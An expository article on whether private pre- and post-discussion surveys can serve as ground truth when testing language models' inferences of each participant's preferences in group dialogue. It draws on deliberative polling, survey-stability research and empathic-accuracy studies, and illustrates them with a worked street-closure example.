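# Private pre- and post-discussion surveys as ground truth for individual preferences in group dialogue

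## How private surveys are used before and after a group discussion

Private surveys are questionnaires that the members of a group answer alone, without the others seeing the answers. Researchers who study group discussion commonly give one before the discussion (the pre-survey) and one after (the post-survey) to see how far people's views moved. Political scientists have run large public events this way since 1994. A newer use for the answers is to check whether a language model can read a conversation among several people and correctly infer what each of them wants. The private answers then serve as the ground truth, the record used to judge whether an inference is right or wrong.

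Lim, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making*, gave a language model group chats in which people in Japan arranged a meal together. The model first listed who took part, which restaurants came up and where the group went. It then inferred who had proposed each place, how each person felt about it, and why. In the paper's sample chat, A pushes for McDonald's, B wonders about something healthier, C argues for a restaurant called Miyamoto, B is "okay with" Miyamoto, and A gives way. It is easy to tell where they ate, but harder to tell whether B wanted Miyamoto or just did not mind it, and the chat may not contain the answer.

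Lim and colleagues checked the model against labels from human annotators who had read the same chats. This is a fair test of whether a model reads a chat the way people do. But the annotators had only B's messages to go on, so checking whether people read B correctly requires asking B.

### Preference, answer, speech and inference

In a hypothetical example, four residents meet to discuss closing their street to cars. Before and after the meeting, each privately rates their support for the closure from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Each also rates, from 0 to 10, how much the outcome matters to them.

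| Resident | Support before | Support after | How much it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Chen | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Dia | 4 | 4 | 8 |

During the meeting Ben says, "I can live with it." Dia says nothing.

"What Ben wants" could mean his actual preference about the street, which nobody observes; his private survey answer, which was 2 before the meeting and 5 after; the five words he said aloud; or the model's inference about him, say that his support is 6. Only the survey answer and the inference are numbers on the same scale, so a test compares those two. Here the model would be off by 4 against the pre-survey and by 1 against the post-survey. Each figure measures the model's error about Ben's actual preference only if his survey answer matches that preference.

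Ben's survey answer can differ from his actual preference even when he is trying to be accurate. Bradburn (1998), in *Polls*, divides answering a survey question into four tasks: understanding the question, generating an answer, fitting it to the format on offer, and editing it. People who already hold an opinion can retrieve it, but those who don't put an answer together from whatever considerations come to mind, which can depend on the question's wording or the items before it. Ben might also accept a closure at weekends and oppose one on weekday mornings, but the scale takes only a single number. Bradburn acknowledges that survey researchers know relatively little about how far standard formats make people simplify complex views. Anyone who treats Ben's 5 as the truth about him is therefore assuming, among other things, that his answers are honest and reasonably stable.

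Dia said nothing in the discussion, so her survey answers are the only direct evidence of her view. A model can guess her view from her silence or from what her neighbours said, or it can decline to answer.

The table also separates position from stake. A person's position is which option they favour, or how far they support a proposal. Their stake is what they stand to gain or lose from the outcome, and how much it matters to them. Before the meeting, Ana has the strongest position on the street but the smallest stake. Dia rates the importance of the outcome at 8, although her position is just below the midpoint, which a reader might mistake for indifference. A model could predict all four positions correctly and still be wrong about who a bad decision would hurt.

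The importance rating captures only part of a stake. Ben might answer 9 because his shop takes deliveries at the kerb or because he drives a parent to hospital, and a model could predict the 9 while inferring the wrong reason. Interviewers can ask about the parts of a stake separately. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an AI agent that interviews each party alone before a negotiation. Its designers told it to explore people's preferences and ideal arrangements, listed importance and boundaries as further topics, and told it to avoid suggesting outcomes of its own.

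### The deliberative poll

The best-developed use of paired private surveys is the deliberative poll. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together to discuss an issue with briefing materials and experts, and then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin first proposed the idea in the *Atlantic Monthly* in August 1988, according to Participedia's *Deliberative Polling®* (2009). He was responding to a weakness of ordinary polls, which is that the typical respondent has barely thought about the question before the interviewer asks it (Fishkin and Luskin, *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, 2005). A deliberative poll estimates what the public would think if it were better informed and had thought more about the issue, rather than what it thinks now.

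*Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, describes the first Deliberative Poll, held in Manchester in April 1994 on the subject of crime. Interviewers surveyed 869 people, a response rate of 74 per cent. Each respondent filled in a questionnaire on their own in the middle of a face-to-face interview. The interviewer waited until the end to invite them to a weekend in Manchester, with expenses and £50, so that people gave their first answers before they had seen any of the project's material or had any reason to prepare. Of those interviewed, 301 came to the weekend.

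People who accept the invitation receive a briefing document setting out the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board whose members hold differing views typically checks it for balance. Bradburn reports a gap of three to eight weeks between the two surveys. Fishkin and Luskin report that during this time participants follow the news more closely and discuss the issues with family, friends and colleagues, mostly people who already agree with them.

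Some polls therefore add a questionnaire on arrival. As Fishkin (2007) explains in *Deliberative polling*, the change from the initial interview to the final questionnaire reflects everything that happened after recruitment, including reading and talking at home, while the change from arrival to the final questionnaire reflects only the weekend. A Danish poll held before the country's 2000 referendum on the euro included this additional questionnaire and showed a difference between the two periods. In the weeks at home, supporters and opponents of the euro each learned more of the facts that suited their own side. Over the weekend, both groups learned more of the facts they had been avoiding.

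On site, the organisers assign participants to small groups at random, so that people meet a wider range of views than they would among friends. Trained moderators draw out the quiet members and hold back the talkative ones. The groups also agree on questions for panels of experts and politicians, who answer them in plenary sessions. In Manchester, the small groups met for five and a half hours in total. The expert sessions took three hours on the Saturday, and questions to members of parliament took two hours on the Sunday. The small-group hours are the interesting part for testing a language model, because that is when participants talk to each other.

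At the end, everyone answers the original questions again in a confidential questionnaire, which Fishkin and Luskin compare to a secret ballot. Bradburn notes that participants fill it in while sitting with their groups but do not discuss their answers, at least not publicly. The group does not have to reach a verdict or sign a joint recommendation. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) regard this as an advantage over citizens' assemblies and similar formats that work towards a group decision, because opinions "can be studied at the individual level", free of pressure to go along with the crowd.

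Many polls also have a control group, a separate sample that answers the same questions without receiving the briefing or joining the discussion. If opinion shifts in both groups, the cause may be an event in the news or answering the questions twice. The Manchester poll had no true control group. America in One Room, the 2019 poll that Fishkin and colleagues analyse, had a control group of 844 people. Its 526 participants spent a long weekend in Dallas and rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after it.

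The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports more than 150 deliberative polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on AI regulation with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, plus control groups of 273 and 67.

Research on AI-assisted deliberation also uses the before-and-after design, including work on the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for a group to agree on. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment with surveys at the start, after a period of reflection, and after the discussion. Between the first and last surveys, opinions moved by nearly the same amount in all three arms, 0.73 to 0.79 points on average. The middle survey let the researchers separate changes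 during the discussion from those during reflection, and they found that groups converged most during the discussion when their members had prepared with the AI.

### From the sample to the individual

The deliberative poll's designers wanted to measure the opinion of a whole public, so they take care to sample randomly and report results as averages or percentages. In Manchester, Luskin and colleagues found a statistically significant shift in the average answer on 35 of 52 items. Reported the same way, the residents' results would be a rise in mean support from 5.25 to 6. That summarizes the group well, but a model that predicted 6 for all four residents after the meeting would match the mean exactly and still be wrong about each resident, by two points for Ana and Dia and by one for Ben and Chen.

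Averaging also reduces errors that matter a great deal for one person. Suppose each private answer contains a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, independent from person to person. Across 301 participants, the error in the mean has a standard deviation of 2/√301, or about 0.12 points, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes, but the error in Ben's own answer still has a standard deviation of 2 points.

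The Manchester results show how much individual movement an average can hide. Mean support for the death penalty hardly changed over the weekend, yet only 58 per cent of participants gave exactly the same answer both times. The figure was 45 per cent for the presumption of innocence, again with almost no net change. Some of the people whose answers changed had presumably reconsidered, but Fishkin and Luskin allow that some individual change may be the "random bouncing-around" of attitudes that people have not fully formed. Knowing who reconsidered and whose answer varied at random makes little difference to an estimate of public opinion, but a test of what a model inferred about a particular participant depends on it.

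Some statistics do show who moved relative to whom. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) use Kendall's τ, which measures how far participants keep their order of support, from least to most supportive, after the discussion. Ignoring ties, τ is the number of pairs of participants that kept their order minus the number that reversed it, divided by the total number of pairs. The four residents make six pairs, and only Ben and Dia change places, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If nobody had changed places, τ would be 1. In two large online polls, one on the metaverse and one on generative AI, people who deliberated had a lower τ than survey-only controls on 97 and 93 per cent of the opinion questions. τ reflects individual changes more closely than a mean does, but it is still one number per question for a whole sample.

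Much AI research that draws on deliberative polls also stays at that level. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares opinion changes after conversations with language models to those in earlier deliberative polls, using the average change on each of 65 policy questions. Goyal and colleagues come closer to the street-meeting task in a third event, which had 617 participants in 116 groups. There they could link transcripts to surveys. They used a language model to code 6,232 statements for support or opposition, among other things, and found that groups whose members voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it. The pattern also held, slightly more weakly, for participants who had not spoken on the topic. But they compared each group's combined codes with the group's shift, and did not use the model to estimate the position of any individual speaker or silent member.

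Checking a model's inference about Ben against Ben's own answer is therefore a new use of an old survey method. It requires a transcript that identifies each speaker, a way to match speakers to their questionnaires, and answers that are reliable enough to trust individually. It has little need for a random sample of the public.

The DEBATE benchmark meets most of these requirements. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,832 people, put them in groups of four and gave each group one of 107 contested topics. After they dropped groups with incomplete or off-topic contributions, 2,788 people in 697 groups remained. Participants privately rated their agreement with a statement on a six-point scale, wrote short public posts and chatted with each of the other three members in turn, then gave a second private rating. Language models played the participants, and one score is the average gap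 between a model's final private rating and the real person's. The models received each person's demographic details, initial private rating and written reasons for it, which a reader of the street meeting would not have. Chuang and colleagues were testing whether models can simulate people, which is a different skill from working out a stranger's view from talk alone. Even after they trained a model on the human discussions, mismatches remained, especially in the private ratings. They suggest, plausibly, that this is because what people say to each other only indirectly constrains what they report in private.

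## Why a private answer might count as the truth about a person

The argument for trusting Ben's private answer about the street closure is that he knows things about his own view that his neighbours cannot observe, and a confidential form lets him report them without an audience. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds…*, apply similar reasoning to passing thoughts and feelings. Because these are subjective, the standard for judging anyone else's guess about them more or less has to come from the person who had them.

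Access alone does not make an answer true. To treat Ben's answer as the truth about him, a researcher has to accept five premises:

1. Ben has a view to report.
2. His answer comes from the moment that the inference is about.
3. Being asked changed neither his view nor what he said at the meeting.
4. His answer is honest.
5. The item asks about the same thing that the model infers.

If all five hold, the gap between the model's inference and Ben's answer is the model's error, apart from any imprecision due to the coarseness of the scale. If any of them fails, the researcher can still calculate the gap, but some of it may come from the survey.

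Suppose the survey also asks Chen about a parking permit scheme he has never heard of. He circles 6 because it seems safe, but on another day he might have circled 3. A model that correctly infers from the meeting that Chen has no opinion on permits could match his answer only by luck.

A survey answer can be accurate when the person gives it but wrong for another point in the discussion. Ana's rating starts at 9, drops to 4 when a neighbour asks how ambulances would get through, and rises to 8 once the organiser explains that the bollards can be removed. A model asked what Ana wanted just after the ambulance question should infer 4, but that answer is off by 5 against the pre-discussion survey and by 4 against the post-discussion survey.

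Filling in the pre-survey might also change how people talk. Suppose Ben argues harder against the closure because he has already committed to a 2 on paper. The 2 still describes him accurately, but the model can infer it more easily than it could if nobody had surveyed the group. The model's score would then overstate how well it infers preferences in ordinary meetings.

If people answer the survey dishonestly, a less accurate model can score higher. Say Chen's landlord is organising the meeting and favours the closure. Chen would rather keep the street open, so his honest rating would be about 3. But he praises the plan in public and, because he is unsure who will read the forms, writes 7 afterwards. A model that infers 7 from his praise gets full marks, while one that detects his reluctance and infers 3 is scored as off by 4.

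The survey item can also differ from what the group discussed. If the residents spend most of the evening on a Sunday trial, which Ben is happy to try, a model might infer support of 8. The survey item was about closing the street permanently, and he answered 5. Each number is right for its own proposal, but the score still records an error of 3.

All five premises are about the answer rather than the transcript. Dia's 4 may be accurate even though she said nothing that would let a reader infer it. So a low score against a true answer does not necessarily mean that the model read the transcript badly.

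### Outside annotators

The usual alternative is to have other people read the conversation and label it. Lim and colleagues had experts in travel behaviour label 47 restaurant chats among groups of three to five friends, then scored OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 against those labels. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that match the experts' with the share of the experts' labels that the model found.

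| What the model had to identify | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Who took part | 1.00 |
| Which restaurants came up | 1.00 |
| Who first mentioned each one | 0.99 |
| Which restaurant the group chose | 0.95 |
| How each person felt about each restaurant | 0.82 |
| How strongly each person pushed a preference | 0.67 |
| How each person responded to others' suggestions | 0.41 |
| Why each person felt as they did | 0.38 |

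The model was nearly perfect on facts stated in the chat, and much weaker on what people left implicit. GPT-5 scored higher than the older GPT-4o on judging responses to others' suggestions (0.41 against 0.27), but barely higher on reasons (0.38 against 0.37). It did best on scheduling constraints, which people tend to state outright, matching the experts on 71 per cent of them. When the experts thought someone supported a restaurant because the whole group could agree on it, the model gave the same reason only 37 per cent of the time. This is a worrying weakness in a mediator, which must distinguish a person's favourite from a compromise they can tolerate.

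The errors also leaned in one direction, with GPT-5 labelling as "agreeable" 96 per cent of the responses that the experts had called moderate. Lim and colleagues conclude that the model rates people as more cooperative "than they actually are", but their evidence shows only that it rated them as more cooperative than the experts did. Either rating could be closer to what the friends felt. Lim and colleagues are more careful when describing their method, where they write that F1 measures alignment with human judgment for the subjective labels.

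The annotators and the model work from the same messages, so they can make the same mistake. Three annotators might all take Dia's silence for consent. They would agree perfectly, and a model that made the same assumption would be scored as correct, even though her private answer was 4 out of 10.

Studies of emotion suggest how large the gap can be, because researchers can ask the writer of a text what it expressed. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or marked it neutral. Six other people and five language models then labelled each post. Human annotators scored an F1 of 0.32 against the writers' own labels when they shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 when they differed on at least two of those. The language models scored 0.40.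 The models also generally agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, so judging them by that agreement would have greatly overstated their accuracy.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports a similar gap in customer service conversations. Agreement between participants' own reports and outside annotators' labels averaged 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Annotators sometimes saw gratitude when participants reported relief, or no emotion at all when participants reported annoyance.

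Supporters and opponents of a street closure are probably easier to tell apart than relief and gratitude, so the gap may be smaller for positions than for emotions. There is less reason to expect this for lukewarm remarks such as B's "okay with" Miyamoto.

For some jobs, annotators are still the right standard. If a meeting assistant has to record what Ben conveyed to the room, the standard is how a fair listener would take his words. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (2024) found that GPT-4's readings matched people's judgments of others' emotions better than their assessments of their own, and argues that an average observer's view may be more relevant to many applications. But a mediator needs Ben's own account if it has to know whether "I can live with it" hides a serious objection.

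### The private rankings behind the restaurant chats

The method that produced Lim and colleagues' chats also collected private answers. In *Text-aided Group Decision-making Process Observation Method (x-GDP)*, Parady, Oyama and Chikaraishi (2023) had groups of friends plan a real meal by group chat while a moderator guided them over Zoom. They collected data on 816 people in 217 groups, mostly students at the University of Tokyo. Each group fixed a date, and then each member proposed at least one restaurant. Before they discussed which one to choose, every member ranked the candidates by personal preference. Members ranked anonymously so that the others' opinions would not affect them, but the researchers could still link rankings to people, since their case studies map each member's top choice.

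These rankings could serve as ground truth for position. If a model infers that B liked Miyamoto and disliked McDonald's, B should have ranked Miyamoto higher, and a researcher could count how often the model gets such pairs in the right order. However, a ranking does not show how far apart the first and second choices were, and someone who would be happy anywhere still has to put one restaurant last. The friends also ranked the restaurants only before debating them, whereas Lim and colleagues asked the model for each person's final perception, so a model that correctly inferred a change of mind would score worse.

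The data contain less information about stakes. In an earlier questionnaire, each person rated from 1 to 7 how important various factors are when they eat out with a group. These ratings describe general priorities, not what someone stood to lose that evening. But they complicate the idea of a purely personal preference, because 71 per cent gave the group's opinion of the restaurant a 6 or 7, while 66 per cent rated their own opinion that highly. For many of these friends, wanting the others to be happy was part of their own preference. Even so, the rankings would be better than the experts' labels for testing whether a model can tell which restaurant each friend preferred.

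### Assigned preferences

Researchers can assign preferences instead of asking about them. In induced-value experiments, a method from economics, each participant receives a private schedule of payments for the possible outcomes. Role-play negotiations often use a confidential sheet of points in the same way. Suppose a volunteer plays Ben with a card that pays £2 if the street closes and £8 if it stays open. His assigned position is to keep it open, and his stake is exactly £6. Because the researchers set this preference, they don't need to know whether he would report it honestly on a form or give a different answer the next day.

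The drawback is that the volunteer's preference comes from the card. He has no shop on the street and no parent to drive to hospital. He may also have motives that the card leaves out, such as wanting to seem reasonable or to finish early, so the card sets exactly what he earns but may not fully describe what he wants. Someone bargaining for £6 also may not hedge, hint or go quiet as people do when their own street is at stake, so a model that became very good at reading role-players could still misread residents.

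In *MIND*, Do, Yoon and Jung (2026) take this approach further by replacing the people with language-model agents, which planned trips in groups of two to four. Each agent had a hidden score from 1 to 10 for how much it should insist on each preference, and the agents tried to infer one another's scores from the conversation. Over 359 inferences, the average error was 1.27 points and the correlation with the true scores was 0.69. These are good results, but the task was easier than it would be in a real meeting. The designers had the agents adjust their tone between warm and tough in proportion to the hidden score, which gave the other agents a built-in clue. They also chose groups with at least three conflicts over preferences scored from 6 to 8, and on those a constant guess of 7 is off by at most 1. Dia, who rates the importance of the outcome at 8 and says nothing, would be a harder case.

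### Choices with real consequences

Economists often trust choices over statements because a person who chooses against their own preference has to live with the result. Parady and colleagues built real consequences into their study by paying participants 4,000 yen (about $30) if they completed all the surveys and proved they had gone to the meal, and only 1,080 yen without proof.

But the group chose the restaurant. Parady and colleagues' breakdown by group size implies that the chosen restaurant was nobody's first choice in 38 of the 217 groups, and everybody's in only 18. About 41 per cent of the 816 people got their own first choice. A model that treated the group's choice as each person's first choice would therefore be wrong about more than half of them. In one group, a man who preferred meat told the others that "if everyone is in for French at Ginza, I don't mind", and they chose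 French. His agreement is weak evidence about his taste in food, since he may simply have wanted dinner with his friends.

A choice that each person makes alone, and that has real consequences, is better evidence. If a secret majority vote settled whether to close the street, Ben would have no reason to vote against his own preference. But the vote would record only which side each person was on, so Ana's 9 and Chen's 6 before the meeting would look identical. The researcher would also need the power to carry out the result, which is feasible for choosing a restaurant and perhaps for closing a street, but not for most of the national policies that deliberative polls cover.

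### Empathic accuracy

Since the 1990s, psychologists have scored guesses about people's thoughts and feelings against those people's own reports. William Ickes, who developed the method, described it in an interview with Bye (2011). His team filmed two people in conversation, then put them in separate rooms, each with a copy of the tape. Each person stopped the tape wherever they distinctly remembered having a thought or feeling, and wrote it down. They then replayed the tape, pausing where their partner had reported something, and wrote their best guess at what it was. In a second version, people outside the conversation watch the tape and guess.

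Judges then compare each guess with the original report. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, four trained judges gave each guess 0 for different content, 1 for similar content and 2 for essentially the same content. The final score is the percentage of available points earned. Ickes called this empathic accuracy. Schroeder, Husman and Hodges (2025), in *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts*, prefer "inferential accuracy", because a poker player can use the same skill to take an opponent's money.

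Scores for inferring another person's thoughts are low. Ickes told Bye that strangers average about 20 per cent and close friends about 30, with married couples similar or slightly higher. The ceiling seems to be around 60. Men in the couples study averaged 20 per cent for their partners' thoughts, the same as Ickes's figure for strangers. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) showed 326 White American students interviews with men who had grown up in the Middle East, and the students averaged 9 per cent. Some tapes are harder than others, so these percentages are not strictly comparable, but they give little reason to expect a model to score anywhere near 100.

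*Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm* (Hall and Schmid Mast, 2007) tested how much accuracy readers lose when they have only the words. Pairs of students were filmed arguing over which films had been most influential in the previous ten years, with $2 for whoever got more of their own choices onto the final list. Other people then tried to infer 16 of the thoughts and feelings the students had reported, for a maximum of 32 points. Those given the standard instructions averaged 9.06 points with the full video, 8.86 with only the audio, 6.12 with a transcript, and 4.15 with silent video. Words were therefore the most useful single source, but a language model that receives only a transcript has less information than the people in the room had.

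Human readers may do no better than the model. *Reading between the lines* compared how accurately GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and 127 students inferred speakers' emotional states from accounts of emotional events in people's lives. The models had only transcripts, but they were at least as accurate as the students, some of whom had watched the videos.

People can also earn points without reading the individual. Hall and Schmid Mast rearranged 17 participants' guesses so that they no longer matched the right moments, and the guesses still earned 1.89 points out of 32, or about 6 per cent. Stereotypes help too. Hodges and Kezer expected students who relied on stereotypes of Middle Eastern men to be less accurate, but found that they were more accurate, perhaps because the stereotypes were milder than the researchers had assumed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* raises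 a similar objection to an early empathy test, which someone who believes that Harvard graduates are self-confident could do well on without considering the person in front of them. A model that knows Ben owns a shop could likewise guess correctly that he opposes the closure without understanding anything he said.

Ickes's method satisfies two of the five premises better than a pre-survey does. Each report is tied to a particular moment, and participants give their reports only after the conversation has ended, so the questions cannot affect what they say in it. But the method relies on memory. People write their reports while watching themselves, and Hall and Schmid Mast warn that they may partly reconstruct their thoughts from what they hear themselves say, which would favour any guesser who relies on the words. Hall and Schmid Mast told participants to report only what they distinctly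 remembered, but could not rule the problem out. Ben's pre-survey avoids it because he answers before the conversation starts.

*ThoughtTrace* (2026) applies the same idea to conversations with AI systems. Users reported why they had sent a message and how they reacted to the reply, and three frontier models tried to infer both from the conversation but consistently had difficulty. Several reasons usually fitted the same text, and the right one often depended on constraints or stakes that did not appear in it. If Ben never mentions driving his parent to hospital, his importance rating of 9 can still be true, but nobody could learn the reason from the transcript.

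## How stable people's answers are

Treating Ben's private answer as ground truth assumes that he still holds the same view of the street closure after he finishes the form. The simplest check is to ask him again. Survey researchers have been doing this since the 1940s, and many people give a different answer the second time, even when nothing relevant seems to have happened in between. Researchers still disagree about why. The reason matters for testing a language model, because Ben's answer is still usable as ground truth if he has a settled view and reports it a little carelessly, but not if he makes up a number on the spot.

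### Non-attitudes

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analyzed repeated interviews with the same Americans over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Based on roll-call votes, he thought about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

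People's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If opinions had drifted gradually, the first interview would have been the worse predictor, so this counts against real changes of mind as the main explanation for the changed answers. Converse argued that only one plausible model produces this pattern, in which some people never change their answer and everyone else answers at random. On that model, 13 matches in 20 would mean that 30 per cent of people have a fixed view and 70 per cent answer at random, half of whom match by luck (30 + 35 = 65 per cent). The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about government's role in housing and electrical power, on which Converse put the group with real opinions at under 20 per cent of the electorate. It fitted other questions less well, and he suggested that a small number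 of people had really changed their minds on those.

Political scientists call the random answers non-attitudes. Chen's 6 on the parking permit scheme would be one of them.

Achen and other political scientists replied that people do have stable attitudes, but vague questions make them hard to report consistently. Converse had anticipated this objection. He found that when people had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview, their answers on it were almost as stable as party loyalty, the most stable thing he measured. If the wording were at fault, their answers should have varied too. But later comparisons of politically informed and uninformed respondents have given mixed results, and some found little difference in stability. Converse's division between people with firm opinions and people who answer at random is therefore probably too sharp.

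His results are fairly encouraging for a street meeting, because answers were more stable on jobs or a visible social group than on foreign aid, and most residents have more reason to think about their own street than foreign aid.

### Mixed feelings

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, begin with a similar finding. Americans answered questions about relations with Russia and about government services in January 1980 and again in June. Only about half gave the same answer both times, against roughly 30 per cent expected by chance. Zaller and Feldman's explanation is that most people have conflicting thoughts about an issue, rather than none. Their theory makes three assumptions:

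- Most people hold considerations, meaning reasons to favour one side, that point in both directions.
- They answer by averaging whichever considerations are on their mind at that moment.
- Chance partly determines which ones come to mind, though recent thoughts are more likely to.

In a 1987 study, interviewers asked people the same questions twice, a month apart, and had them talk about the issues. In May, one teacher emphatically wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher did not mention schools and wanted cuts because government was too big. When interviewers asked people to stop and think before answering, about 75 per cent showed some sign of conflict in their views on each of three issues.

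On this account, Ben's 2 is a real report, but only of the thoughts he happened to have when he answered, perhaps about a delivery van that had got stuck on the corner that morning. A week later he might remember a child's near miss on the same corner and write 5. His lasting attitude is then the average of the answers he would give on many different days.

Some psychologists go further and argue that people construct a preference when asked for it. Zaller and Feldman cite a 1991 model by Wilson and Hodges in which attitudes are "temporary constructs" put together from a large store of conflicting ideas. They also describe a Cold War experiment in which only 37 per cent of people supported letting communist reporters into the United States when asked directly, but 73 per cent did when interviewers had first asked about American reporters in Russia. Other psychologists maintain that people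 often just recall an opinion they formed earlier. Both probably happen, and Bradburn's account of survey answers allows for both.

Even if Ben constructs his answer, it can still be informative, because he draws on a different store of ideas from Ana and will usually arrive at a lower number. The reporters experiment points to a separate problem. If an earlier question on the form raises everyone's support by 2 points, it will do so on both occasions, and the answers will look stable.

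In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) reject both non-attitudes (answers from people with no real opinion) and poor questions as the main cause of instability. They asked people to choose between two options, gave them a few similar questions, and then repeated the original one moments later. On average across 53 surveys, 23.0 per cent of people changed their answer, compared with the 50 per cent expected if everyone answered at random. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeated question. Jenke and King also compared the original wording of four questions from a major election survey with improved versions, and found no significant difference in stability. They attribute much of the instability to randomness inherent in people. *Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics*, a summary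 of related work, concludes that people have stable preferences but give error-prone answers.

In most of their questions, people compared unfamiliar packages of attributes, which is harder than saying whether to close a street, so 23 per cent may be too high for Ben and his neighbours. But answers to simpler questions also change. Jenke and King estimate that between 11 and 33 per cent of people in a 1948 panel changed their reported vote choice within a month.

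If preferences are stable, the 23 per cent of answers that changed limits how accurately any model can predict answers to a yes-or-no item. If everyone departs from their usual answer with the same probability p, two answers from the same person differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which equals 0.23 when p is about 0.13. A model that knew everyone's usual answer would then match 87 per cent of the answers. If all the instability came instead from 46 per cent of people answering at random, while the rest always gave the same answer, the best possible match would be 77 per cent.

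### The Meta Community Forum polls

Two of the online deliberative polls that Goyal and colleagues analysed, the Meta Community Forums of 2022 and 2023, used the kind of survey this method relies on. Changes in the control groups' answers, on a scale from 0 to 10, show how much people's ratings move without deliberation.

| | Controls, 2022 | Deliberators, 2022 | Controls, 2023 | Deliberators, 2023 |
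|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,101 | 6,342 | 1,094 | 1,529 |
| Median Kendall's τ | 0.296 | 0.248 | 0.385 | 0.327 |
| Median change in variance | −6.8% | −4.0% | −5.8% | −9.3% |
| Median mean reversion | 0.582 | 0.591 | 0.526 | 0.564 |
| "No opinion", first survey | 9.4% | 7.3% | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| "No opinion", second survey | 7.6% | 3.3% | 8.2% | 5.9% |

A τ of 0.296 means that about 65 per cent of pairs of people kept their order and 35 per cent swapped, which is a lot for people who had not discussed anything.

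Still, τ is only a rough guide to reliability, the share of variation in answers that reflects lasting differences between people. It is based only on the order of people's answers, not the distance between them, and is usually lower than an ordinary correlation. If the two sets of answers followed a joint bell curve, the controls' τ values would correspond to correlations of about 0.45 and 0.57. Ties complicate the comparison. Goyal and colleagues broke them by adding a small random number to each person's answers, the same one both times, so two people who tied in both surveys count as keeping their order, while chance decides for a pair who tied only once. They also left out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either survey, who may have the least settled views. And some controls may have changed their minds between the surveys, which lowers τ even if both answers were accurate.

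Mean reversion, the tendency of high first answers to fall and low ones to rise, gives a second estimate of stability. Goyal and colleagues measure it as the correlation between a person's first answer and their later change, with the sign reversed. If the spread of answers stays the same, it equals √((1 − r)/2), where r is the correlation between the two answers. Purely random answers would give 0.71 and perfectly stable ones 0. With an allowance for the small fall in variance, the controls' figures imply an r of about 0.37 in 2022 and 0.49 in 2023. These are rough calculations from medians over many questions, but together with τ they suggest an r of around 0.4 to 0.6.

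Deliberation added only slightly to mean reversion, the tendency of people who give an extreme answer once to give a milder one next time. So when someone like Ben moves from 2 to 5 after a meeting, part of the shift might have happened without the meeting.

The variance results suggest that deliberators' lower τ partly reflects real changes of mind. Among controls, opinions drew slightly closer together on nearly every question, which Goyal and colleagues attribute to panel conditioning, the effect of having taken the survey before. Among deliberators, opinions spread further apart on 39 per cent of the questions in 2022 and 9 per cent in 2023. Discussion evidently moved people in different ways on different issues. But both real changes of mind and unreliable answers can lower τ, so the controls are the better guide to reliability.

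"No opinion" answers fell by more than half among deliberators in 2022 and by about a third in 2023, and fell much less among controls. Some people apparently arrived without a view and formed one during the discussion. If the form had not offered "no opinion", they would have had to pick a number, as Chen did on permits.

### The ceiling on a score

Suppose each answer is the sum of a person's lasting attitude and an error that varies between occasions and is unrelated to the attitude. Suppose also that, across a large group of residents, the attitudes have a standard deviation of 2.4 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.8. The answers then have a standard deviation of √(2.4² + 1.8²) = 3 points. Reliability is the variance of the attitudes divided by the variance of the answers, 5.76/9 = 0.64.

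If the same people answer twice, only their lasting attitudes are common to both answers, so the two sets of answers correlate at 0.64. This is why researchers use a retest to estimate reliability. The attitudes themselves correlate with a single set of answers at 2.4/3 = 0.80, the square root of 0.64. Even perfect inferences of every resident's lasting attitude would therefore correlate with the answers at only 0.80. If a model's inferences correlate with the answers at 0.60, dividing by 0.80 gives an estimated correlation of 0.75 with the lasting attitudes. Psychologists call this Spearman's correction.

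For items about as reliable as those in the Meta polls, which had retest correlations of 0.4 to 0.6, the ceiling would be about 0.63 to 0.77, so a raw score of 0.55 would be much better than it looks.

The correction can also overstate a model's score. Suppose the true reliability is 0.81, but the retest comes months later, when some people have changed their minds, and gives an estimate of only 0.64. The correction then raises an observed score of 0.60 to 0.75 instead of 0.67. Researchers should therefore report the uncorrected score as well.

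A better remedy is to ask several questions about the same thing and average the answers. If each of four equally good items has a reliability of 0.45 and their errors are independent, the average has a reliability of 0.77 and the ceiling rises from 0.67 to 0.88.

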